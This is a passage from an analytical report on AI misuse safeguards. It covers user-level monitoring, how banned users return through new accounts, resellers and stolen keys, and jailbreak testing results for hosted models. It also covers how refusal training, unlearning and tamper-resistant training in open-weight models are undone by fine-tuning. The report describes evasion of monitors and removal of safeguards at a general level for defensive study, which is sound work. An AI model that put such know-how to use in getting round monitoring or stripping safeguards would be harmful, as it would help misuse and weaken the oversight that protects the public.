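Their alternative keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a user's whole history, and a language model judges the user from these. A monitor that reads only the latest requests misses earlier harmful ones if the user sends enough ordinary requests in between. With a larger model as the judge, assessing whole users instead of single requests raised the score on split tasks from 0.71 to 0.86. With the retrained Llama Guard, the score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

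False alarms remained a serious problem. When one in 400 of an attacker's requests was harmful and the detectors were set to catch 90% of cases, only 18.4% of the user-level monitor's alarms were correct, compared with 0.4% for the single-request detector. The false-positive rates in the paper are one minus the share of correct alarms, so it is unclear what proportion of honest users the monitor would flag. A developer using such a system would need people to check its alarms before banning anyone.

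### How banned users return

The user-level monitor works only if the developer can tell which requests come from the same person. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can switch accounts, but argue that switching takes time and money and may itself look unusual. They suggest stronger identity or payment checks to make switching harder.

Well-organised groups seem able to withstand bans. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya application regained access within days of the ban, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. In its report, Anthropic also accuses Alibaba of using Claude's answers to train its own models, first through a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from the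 company between May and July 2026. Bans probably work better against individuals, who have fewer accounts in reserve and less help getting new ones.

Resellers make it hard to tell who is asking. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Monitoring that treated the account as one person would have made the worrying project hard to pick out from the others.

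Stolen credentials cause a related problem, because the misuse appears under an honest customer's name. The data thieves in the table took API keys from their victims' software suppliers and used one of the keys to attack other organisations. If the developer blocks a stolen key, the customer also loses access until they get a new one.

Some customers also arrange for the developer not to retain their data, often for good privacy reasons. A filter can still block their requests as they arrive, as it did in the chikungunya case, but investigators have little or no history to search. The platform used a service without data retention to hide its content, and its scientists kept using Claude through it after the ban. Anthropic now argues that access to its strongest biological capabilities should require some data retention and user vetting.

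Users can also move to another company's model. Six months after OpenAI reported on false job applicants, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a fraudulent employment scheme that was run from North Korea and used Claude, though the people involved may have been different. A developer can ban only its own users, which is one reason Anthropic shares its findings with competitors.

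### What nobody sees

Everything known about these cases comes from people who got caught. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but that count doesn't show how many similar accounts it missed. A rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection. Anthropic also chose the cases in its 2026 report because they were notable and novel, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse.

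Outsiders can check little of the company's account. The National (2026) quoted a user of the social network X who complained that Anthropic's claims could not be verified. The complaint is fair about the biological cases, because Anthropic withheld the details needed to check them. It published more about some of the cyber cases, including internet addresses and the names of malicious programs, which other security teams can look for.

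For the weapons cases, Anthropic uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to the people involved. The group in Yemen had already built simulation software that runs offline without Claude, so the bans could not stop the group from using it.

The developer of a downloaded model does not get even this partial view. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user in China had Claude write software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and also connected the software to a model running on an internal network. Anthropic could see enough of the work done through Claude to notice when the user changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan, and it banned the accounts. The ban had no effect on the second model. If that model was open-weight, as seems likely, its developer could not have intervened either.

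Before AI companies began reporting such cases, governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators uncovered weapons programmes by piecing together evidence from recovered hardware and public sources. They would still have to rely on these methods to uncover work done entirely on downloaded models.

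## How far hosted safeguards have improved under attack

Most public evidence on whether hosted safeguards have become harder to beat comes from authorized testing. Governments, developers and outside firms have testers look for jailbreaks and record how long the search takes or how many attempts succeed. By these measures, the best-defended systems have improved a great deal since 2024. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from repairing safeguards after attacks and how much from building better ones.

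### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known figures come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in December 2025 after two years of testing. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first and more than 7 hours on the second. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a jailbreak like the second.

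The UK government announced this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, but two systems are limited evidence for that claim. The institute did not name them or say whether the same company made both, so the second may not be a later generation of the first.

The two times also measure different tasks. On the first system, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, while on the second the expert had to develop a new one. If the first developer had patched the public attack, the expert would have needed a new one there too, and nobody knows how long that would have taken. Some of the 40-fold difference may therefore come from the first developer leaving a known attack unpatched.

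The institute found universal jailbreaks on every system it tested. The forbidden information it could extract with them was almost as accurate as that from a similar model with no safeguards. Such attacks may be impossible to rule out. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it.

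The proof doesn't show how to find that prompt or how long the search takes. Vassilev's goal is to make new exploits cost more to find than attackers can spend. The rise from minutes to hours is progress toward that goal, but an organised group can easily afford seven hours of an expert's time.

### Anthropic's bounties and public challenge

Anthropic has published results from three rounds of human attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers. It reported the first two in February 2025 and the third, on the redesigned classifiers, in 2026.

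| | First bounty | Public challenge | Tests of the redesigned classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 | Not published |
| Time spent attacking | Over 3,000 hours (estimate) | About 3,700 hours | Over 1,700 hours |
| Volume | Not published | Over 300,000 chat interactions | 198,000 attempts |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One | None |

In the first bounty, participants had two months to find a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded, but they were attacking the early prototype that refused far too many harmless requests, so the result is weak evidence about any filter practical enough to deploy.

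The public challenge tested the improved version with eight questions about chemical weapons. The safeguards held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. A second was borderline, because the participant had to feed the model parts of an answer and rework the jailbreak for some questions. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

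Participants in the challenge had an advantage over real attackers because they could quickly learn from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also patched nothing that week, so it made no use of the five days of failed attempts before anyone succeeded.

Anthropic reports that testers of its redesigned classifiers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts and no universal jailbreak. The absence of a universal jailbreak by itself is weak evidence that the redesign helped. If the redesign had achieved nothing and testers still found universal jailbreaks at the challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 1,700 hours of testing would be e^(−1,700/3,700), or about 63%. The fall in lesser failures once the classifier could read question and answer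 together is better evidence, because it rests on more cases.

Anthropic also mentions a bounty on the first-generation classifiers that produced one universal jailbreak. This may be the public challenge under another name.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after what it described as extensive internal and external red-teaming. Soon afterwards, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. Anthropic also said that some of the published outputs did not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

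Part of the dispute was over what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic calls something a true jailbreak only if it defeats the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something like a bioweapon, while many jailbreakers count any answer the model was supposed to refuse. Anthropic's definition is closer to what matters for public safety, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own review to know whether an output meets it.

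### Old jailbreaks on new models

0DIN, a bounty programme that rewards researchers for reporting jailbreaks, tests each new model against its catalogue of known jailbreaks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of these worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The figures are 0DIN's own and unaudited, and the firm sells a scanner for this kind of test. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model before the run was complete.

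The drop would be large even if the true figure for Fable 5 were several times higher, but it is a drop in the success of old attacks. 0DIN asks its researchers to disclose their findings responsibly, so Anthropic may well have known about many of these jailbreaks and trained its safeguards against them. That would be a good example of repairs carrying over from one release to the next, but it would not show how well Fable 5 resists unreported attacks. Hall also does not give the size of the catalogue or the criteria for a successful jailbreak.

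Raw counts of jailbreaks don't distinguish trivial bypasses from dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale that does so for cyber misuse. The scale, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four criteria: how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Capability gain carries the most weight. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores zero for capability gain, so 130 such jailbreaks could matter less than one that unlocks the model's full abilities.

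FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has made the most careful comparison of safeguards across companies. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They tried these on hosted models in June and July 2026, using 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. To save money, they screened each attack on a small sample and ran the full set only for attacks that passed. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

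| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure, from *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker would have to spend if a universal jailbreak of this kind exists. None of the costs are market prices, and they all assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which somebody starting from nothing would have to build first.

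Over three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok 4.5. The true totals may be higher. When people checked a sample of 600 answers, they found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. Davies had described a similar but smaller spread between companies in December 2025, when his team took between half an hour and five hours to break the latest models.

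FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8, the model on which 0DIN counted 91 working jailbreaks a few weeks earlier. Both results can be right, because a jailbreak that works on a few questions could be in 0DIN's count but would fall well short of FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

The clean results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol apply only to fixed attacks, which an attacker writes in advance and does not adjust to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they cost much more to run, but note that they can work especially well on the best-defended models. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak on Sol, but experts from the UK AI Security Institute, who could adapt their attacks, broke the safeguards on GPT-5.6 in every round of testing.

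### Biology and everything else

The largest gains are in biology, so these results may not mean that hosted safeguards in general have become much stronger. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes to jailbreak it for other harmful purposes. The institute has also seen models answer some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

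Companies have put more work into biology safeguards, often by building monitors for that subject alone. The institute adds that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because a strict filter inconveniences fewer people. Requests about computer security are harder to sort, since an attacker and a company's own security staff may both ask how to find a flaw in a program.

OpenAI's own tests show the difference too. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases in a deliberately difficult test set, but 80.6% of the cyber cases. xAI made clear progress only in biology. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 and sometimes did worse.

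Cyber safeguards seem to be improving at some companies. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5, close to the seven hours it needed for a biology jailbreak of the best system in its 2025 report. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Some of that gain may come from blocking more activity of every kind, since OpenAI admits that the stricter filters hinder harmless users.

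Attackers have also improved. Davies said that each time the defenders made progress, his team responded with more sophisticated attacks, and that a lasting solution was a long way off. The UK AI Security Institute developed the automated attack that got past single-request filters at Anthropic and OpenAI, and announced it in February 2026. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes the red team using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax.

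Attack times are difficult to compare across years because attackers improve. If a more skilled team with better tools needs as long in 2026 as an earlier team did in 2025, the defences must have improved. Hours of expert time also leave out the work done by computers and the much shorter time in which somebody can reuse the finished tool on another model. Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says that his team is working on better ones.

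### What caused the gains

Over the same period, companies added layers of defence, repaired known weaknesses and trained more capable models. Of these changes, greater capability looks like the weakest explanation for the improvement in safeguards. Davies recalled that some people once expected smarter models to understand a harmful request well enough to resist any attempt to trick them.

The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how well the models resisted attacks in a public competition. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line fit accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but not by nearly enough to explain a change from ten minutes to seven hours. Davies acknowledged that GPQA is an imperfect measure of capability. The competition also covered many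 kinds of malicious request, so the figure might be different for biological misuse alone.

Making a model more capable can even help the attacker. If a company upgrades its main model but not the weaker model that monitors it, the main model may be able to interpret a disguised request that the monitor cannot.

GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.5, but the two models resisted jailbreaks about equally well when OpenAI tested them without their surrounding classifiers. On severe biology requests, Sol avoided an unsafe answer 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI treats the jailbreak results as a rough guide because it is still changing the test, but they suggest that any large gain in GPT-5.6's protection came from the safeguards around the model. Training can help when a company directs it at jailbreak resistance, as OpenAI says it did for the later Astra model.

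There is better evidence for added layers. The institute links progress since 2024 to new safety training, real-time monitors such as Anthropic's classifiers, and greater efforts to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. It adds that every weakness it found involves a known class of attack that other companies already defend against.

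The institute concludes more broadly that effort and investment determine how strong a safeguard is. This is plausible, and the institute has worked closely with several of the companies, but it has published no spending figures for others to test the claim against. Even if the claim is correct, it would not show how much repair contributes, because a company can spend the same money on a new classifier or on a team that patches the old one.

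Repair and redesign also overlap. Anthropic's exchange classifier was a new design that repaired a weakness testers had found.

In FAR.AI's study, Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected companies to have patched the exact versions in circulation. If they are right, routine patching stops people who paste in a prompt from a forum. It evidently did not stop the rewritten versions on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

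### One system before and after a patch

Comparing two systems cannot isolate the effect of repair, because the systems differ in many other ways. The 7-hour system's developer may have patched faster, but the system may also have had a different model, different training and more filters. To measure repair, a tester has to attack one system, let the developer patch it, and attack it again.

OpenAI did a small version of this before launching GPT-5.6. It used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The jailbreak itself barely reduced the model's abilities. With blocking switched off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. (Some of the jailbreaks that beat Anthropic's classifiers reduced ability much more, cutting Claude's score on a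 science test from 74% to as low as 32%.) With blocking switched on, Sol completed 10.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak, and none after OpenAI added further mitigations.

This is good evidence that a developer can close a bypass it knows about. But OpenAI chose both the attack and the repair, and it retested only that attack. An attacker who loses one jailbreak will look for another, so the time it takes to find the next one is a more useful measure.

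A fuller test would time a team of experts finding a universal jailbreak. The developer would patch it and change nothing else, and the team would then search for another. A much longer second search would suggest that the patch had also blocked related attacks, while one of similar length would suggest that it had removed only one jailbreak out of many. The team would also learn about the system during the first search, which would shorten the second regardless of the patch. To account for this, a comparison team could search for two different jailbreaks on an unpatched copy.

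The institute's work with OpenAI comes closest to such a test, though it is incomplete for GPT-5.5. OpenAI updated the model's safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

Over several rounds, the institute reported jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and OpenAI improved the system in response. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and some worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Its testers had help that real attackers would not get, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the monitor's written reasoning and immediate notice of what the classifiers had flagged. OpenAI has not published how long each round took, so it is unclear whether later jailbreaks were harder to find. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each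 reported jailbreak, and the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

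## What safeguards fixed in released weights can and cannot do

OpenAI still controlled GPT-5.6, so it could respond to each jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute found. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights has to choose its safeguards before release, from five main kinds.

| Safeguard | What the developer changes | What someone with the weights must do to undo it | What happens to the capability |
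|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model's tendency to decline harmful requests | Retrain or edit the model until it complies | Hidden |
| Filters supplied with the model | Nothing in the model, because the filter is separate software | Run the model without the filter | Fully present |
| Unlearning (training a model to lose knowledge it already has) | The model's use of that knowledge | Retrain the model for a short time | Mostly hidden |
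| Tamper-resistant training | How the model responds to later retraining | Find a form of retraining that the defence does not withstand | Hidden, and sometimes damaged along with other abilities |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | What the model learns in the first place | Teach the model the missing material, or supply it in documents | Absent, if the filtering was thorough |

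Whether a capability is hidden or absent matters more for released weights than for a hosted model. A safeguard in released weights that only hides a capability has to withstand every later attempt to bring it out, because it can't be repaired. If the model never learned the capability, there is nothing to uncover, so no patch is needed. Someone can still teach it to the model or supply the missing facts, but they have to get the material first.

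It can be hard to tell whether a developer has removed an ability from a model or only suppressed it, since the model may fail the same test either way. The usual way to find out is to try to bring the ability back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier papers that argue that an ability staying missing after many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that the model lacks it.

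### Refusal training

Dombrowski and colleagues used their Safety Gap Toolkit to measure what refusal training leaves behind. They took ten models from Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 families, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights, and tested each one before and after removing its safeguards. To measure knowledge, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects that also matter for weapons and cyber attacks. To measure willingness, they had a language model write 1,111 openly harmful questions and counted how many each model would answer. They then multiplied the two results:

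effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × share of harmful requests answered.

The safety gap is the difference between this figure after the safeguards are gone and the figure before.

On the biology questions, accuracy in the Llama family rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while the models without safeguards answered up to 95%. Refusal training had evidently changed which requests the models answered without affecting their underlying knowledge.

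The gap also widened with size. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, because refusals improved along with knowledge. Once the refusals were removed, the larger models' extra knowledge was fully reflected in their scores. At 85% accuracy, for example, a model that answers 5% of harmful requests scores about 0.04, and one that answers 95% scores about 0.81. A developer that tested only the original models would see almost no difference in risk between a small model and a very large one.

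Multiplying accuracy by willingness is a rough approximation. A model that guessed at random among four choices but answered every harmful request would score 0.25, and a model may do worse on a dangerous task than on harmless questions about the same subject. Two model families are also a small sample. But accuracy and willingness are each informative on their own, and the finding that knowledge survives does not depend on multiplying them.

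*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, tested more models against a more persistent attacker. It subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, some imitating an attacker and others a business adapting a model for an innocent purpose. For each combination of model and method, software tried 40 settings. The researchers kept the settings that produced the most harmful answers, provided that the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

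That condition matters because tampering can badly damage a model's capabilities. When the researchers dropped it, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. A model that damaged may comply with any request, but it would be of little use to somebody planning an attack.

An automated judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. All 21 models could be pushed above 0.74 with their general abilities largely intact. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. One of these, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had little protection at the start, when it scored 0.64.

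Fine-tuning for harmless purposes also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, though to a lesser extent. A hospital that trains a model on its own records could weaken the model's refusals without intending to or noticing.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models as among the most popular open-weight models, but all were small, with at most 8 billion weights. Larger size did not seem to help, since Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 in preliminary tests. The judge's score also does not establish that an answer is correct, and small models probably give many answers that are detailed but wrong. The study is strong evidence that refusals can be removed. The results from the Safety Gap Toolkit are more useful for estimating how much dangerous knowledge models have.

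Filters supplied with the weights take even less effort to defeat, since an attacker can simply leave them switched off.

### Unlearning

Unlearning targets a model's knowledge of a chosen subject. After ordinary training, the developer trains the model further to do badly on that subject and as well as before on everything else. In one method, circuit breaking, the developer trains small additions to the network that scramble its internal activity only when the text is about a harmful topic. The model then answers questions on that topic poorly even if it does not refuse.

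In ordinary tests, circuit breaking can appear to work as well as keeping a model from ever learning the subject. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with filtering much of the dangerous material out of the training data. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions about biological threats, and filtering did slightly better on a harder kind of question.

The researchers then retrained both kinds of model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The protection from circuit breaking quickly disappeared, while the filtered models showed no more knowledge of pathogens than before. The articles could not have supplied knowledge of pathogens, so the circuit-broken models must already have contained it.

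Other unlearning methods have done no better. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone them within dozens of training steps, each a small update of the weights. Researchers who propose a new defence often claim that it resists retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers test these defences, the longest that Casper and colleagues know of one lasting is several hundred steps.

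A developer could also try to replace true knowledge with false. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite 24,453 biology documents to include errors, then mixed the results into the training data of their filtered models. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on questions about biological threats. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar with biological concepts, which helped them guess.

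### Tamper-resistant training

Some developers train a model to resist later retraining. They simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model for harm, and adjust the weights so that the simulated attack works less well. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a well-known version called TAR. The paper described TAR as the first method to remain robust under the red-teaming in the paper, and as evidence that progress on the problem was possible.

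The paper thanked five outside researchers for useful discussions. All five also co-wrote a sceptical reply, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The reply concluded from several case studies that these defences are extremely hard to evaluate and that the tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

Dombrowski and colleagues, who drew on this work for their own toolkit, report that small differences in hyperparameters (training settings such as the size of each update to the weights) were enough to remove safeguards meant to resist tampering. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use TAR as a comparison. They cite tests, including those of Qi and colleagues, in which TAR struggled to withstand fine-tuning, made models less fluent, and removed abilities unrelated to the harm it was meant to prevent.

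It makes sense that such small changes could reverse a verdict on a defence, because its designer tests it against a limited number of attacks and a single missed attack is enough to defeat it. Qi and colleagues recommend that researchers limit their claims to narrow, well-defined kinds of attacker that they have tested against thoroughly.

The 21 models in the Waterloo and FAR.AI study included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, using weights published by the defences' designers. Most of the defences made little difference. With CRL, for example, the worst-case harm score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but even before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of this loss came from answering in the wrong format, but most came from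 wrong answers. TAR's harm score may therefore be lower partly because the model had become worse at answering questions of any kind.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and found none that withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. They then showed how much a defence's success depends on the strength of the attack. They weakened one attack to at most 64 training steps, with only 2% of the training data harmful, and tuned a defence called Booster to resist it. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the harm score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every defence and setting they tried in this experiment. Testing only the weak attack could therefore have made Booster look almost completely successful.

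Defences of this kind may still help honest users, such as businesses that adapt a model and want it to keep refusing harmful requests. CRL did nothing against deliberate attacks, but it modestly reduced the average harm score after innocent fine-tuning, from 0.35 to 0.26.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The strongest results so far come from leaving dangerous material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on the full collection and others on a version with material related to biological threats removed.

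The filter first searches each document for a list of terms such as "pathogen" and lets it through if it contains fewer than two of them. Over 90% of documents pass this search. A small classifier then identifies which of the rest are about the unwanted subjects. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search had caught, about 8% of the main collection. They saw no loss in the model's ability on unrelated subjects, although a filter this blunt must discard a lot of harmless biology.

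Measuring ignorance was difficult. On the biology part of WMDP, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model judges each answer separately, so it cannot compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

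The researchers then tried to teach the models the removed subjects, retraining them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. An attacker needs far more text to teach a filtered model a scientific subject than to restore an ability that a safeguard has only hidden.

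O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that this is enough. Those 300 million tokens are equal to about 0.05% of the models' original training data. The researchers point out that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more. They think the harder part for an attacker may be assembling good training material, especially if the material is dangerous rather than a harmless stand-in, but nobody has established how much that would slow them down.

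#### Supplying the missing facts

An attacker can also avoid retraining the model by putting the relevant information in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then gave each model the questions with the relevant abstracts. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstracts, but neither this nor any other combination of defences held when the researchers fine-tuned the models as well as supplying the abstracts.

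How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs from the model. If the answer is already in a document the attacker has found, the model adds little, because the attacker could read the document. A real project would require finding many documents, judging which to trust and combining them. Human experts do this much better than novices, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test in large models. If so, filtering would protect against more than these open-book results suggest.

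#### What filtering can leave out

Filtering training data seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. In other studies, models trained without toxic or generally harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up abusiveness or a willingness to agree to harmful requests from almost any text, because neither requires precise knowledge, while detailed facts about a virus come from a small number of documents that a developer can remove. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it as speculation.

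Cybersecurity falls between the two. The skills for attacking a network overlap heavily with those for defending it and with ordinary programming, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate them. They also note that models can sometimes infer things that no single training document contains, so a larger model might work out part of what a filter removed. This is a reason for caution about *Deep Ignorance*, which tested only small models that were weaker than others of their size, and only on questions with fixed answers.

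Data filtering had less encouraging results in a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the model's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. With refusals trained out of both, the two models did about equally well on biology.

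The two findings are compatible, because halving a dataset is very different from removing nearly every relevant document. A model can still learn a fact from the half that remains. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering probably depend on how a developer does it, and complain that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them properly.

### Testing for the worst case before release

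Because refusals are so easy to remove, a developer who wants to know what it is about to release has to test the model without them. OpenAI ran misuse tests on gpt-oss-120b for this purpose before releasing it. Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but could not build a similar one from scratch.

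They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its abilities. For biology, they trained it further on specialist data and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises. They mainly compared the results with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had judged to be below High capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

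The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On a separate set of tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The cyber training helped very little. The retrained model still scored below o3, and no model OpenAI tested could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

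OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that were already available, reasoning that a release adds little risk if attackers can already download something as good. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable, by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other models, so the real margin may have been even smaller. They warn that if each release is judged only against existing models, a series of small improvements could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a significant step.

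Few outsiders could have matched the resources behind this test, but Wallace and colleagues list ways a later attacker might do better. The attacker could, for example, use more varied training data, restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, or write more elaborate software to divide a long task among several copies of a model.

The cyber results seem the most likely to become outdated. Most of the failures had little to do with security knowledge. The model misjudged time limits, had trouble using its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Better software around the model might correct some of these faults without changing the weights. OpenAI tried several simple aids of this kind and none added more than four percentage points, but people will keep inventing others. More computing power would also help. The researchers estimated that the model could solve 75% of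 the professional-level exercises with 367 attempts at each, which a well-funded group working offline could afford.

OpenAI can repeat the test whenever methods improve. If a later test showed that gpt-oss was dangerous, the company could still warn people, and governments could prepare.

Most developers have not published even a test that may go out of date. When the journal version of their review appeared in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harm. Dombrowski and colleagues had found in 2025 that Meta reported checking its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but did not give its methods or results. Alibaba had published a short safety evaluation of Qwen-2.5, apparently done with the safeguards still in place, and DeepSeek had reported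 no safety evaluation of R1.

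## What it costs to defeat each kind of safeguard

OpenAI's test showed what gpt-oss could do for an attacker who had already removed its refusals. Removing them takes time and money, and so does jailbreaking a hosted model. Attackers face seven kinds of burden, most of which are greater for someone attacking a hosted model than for someone who holds the weights.

| Part of the cost | Attacker of a hosted model | Holder of the weights | Can attackers share it? |
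|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a method | Minutes to many hours of expert work, depending on the developer | Often nothing, because public tools exist | Yes, but a jailbreak that spreads is easier for the developer to notice |
| Applying it | A little extra work in each session | Minutes to hours, once per model | Yes for weights, because one person can upload an altered copy for everyone |
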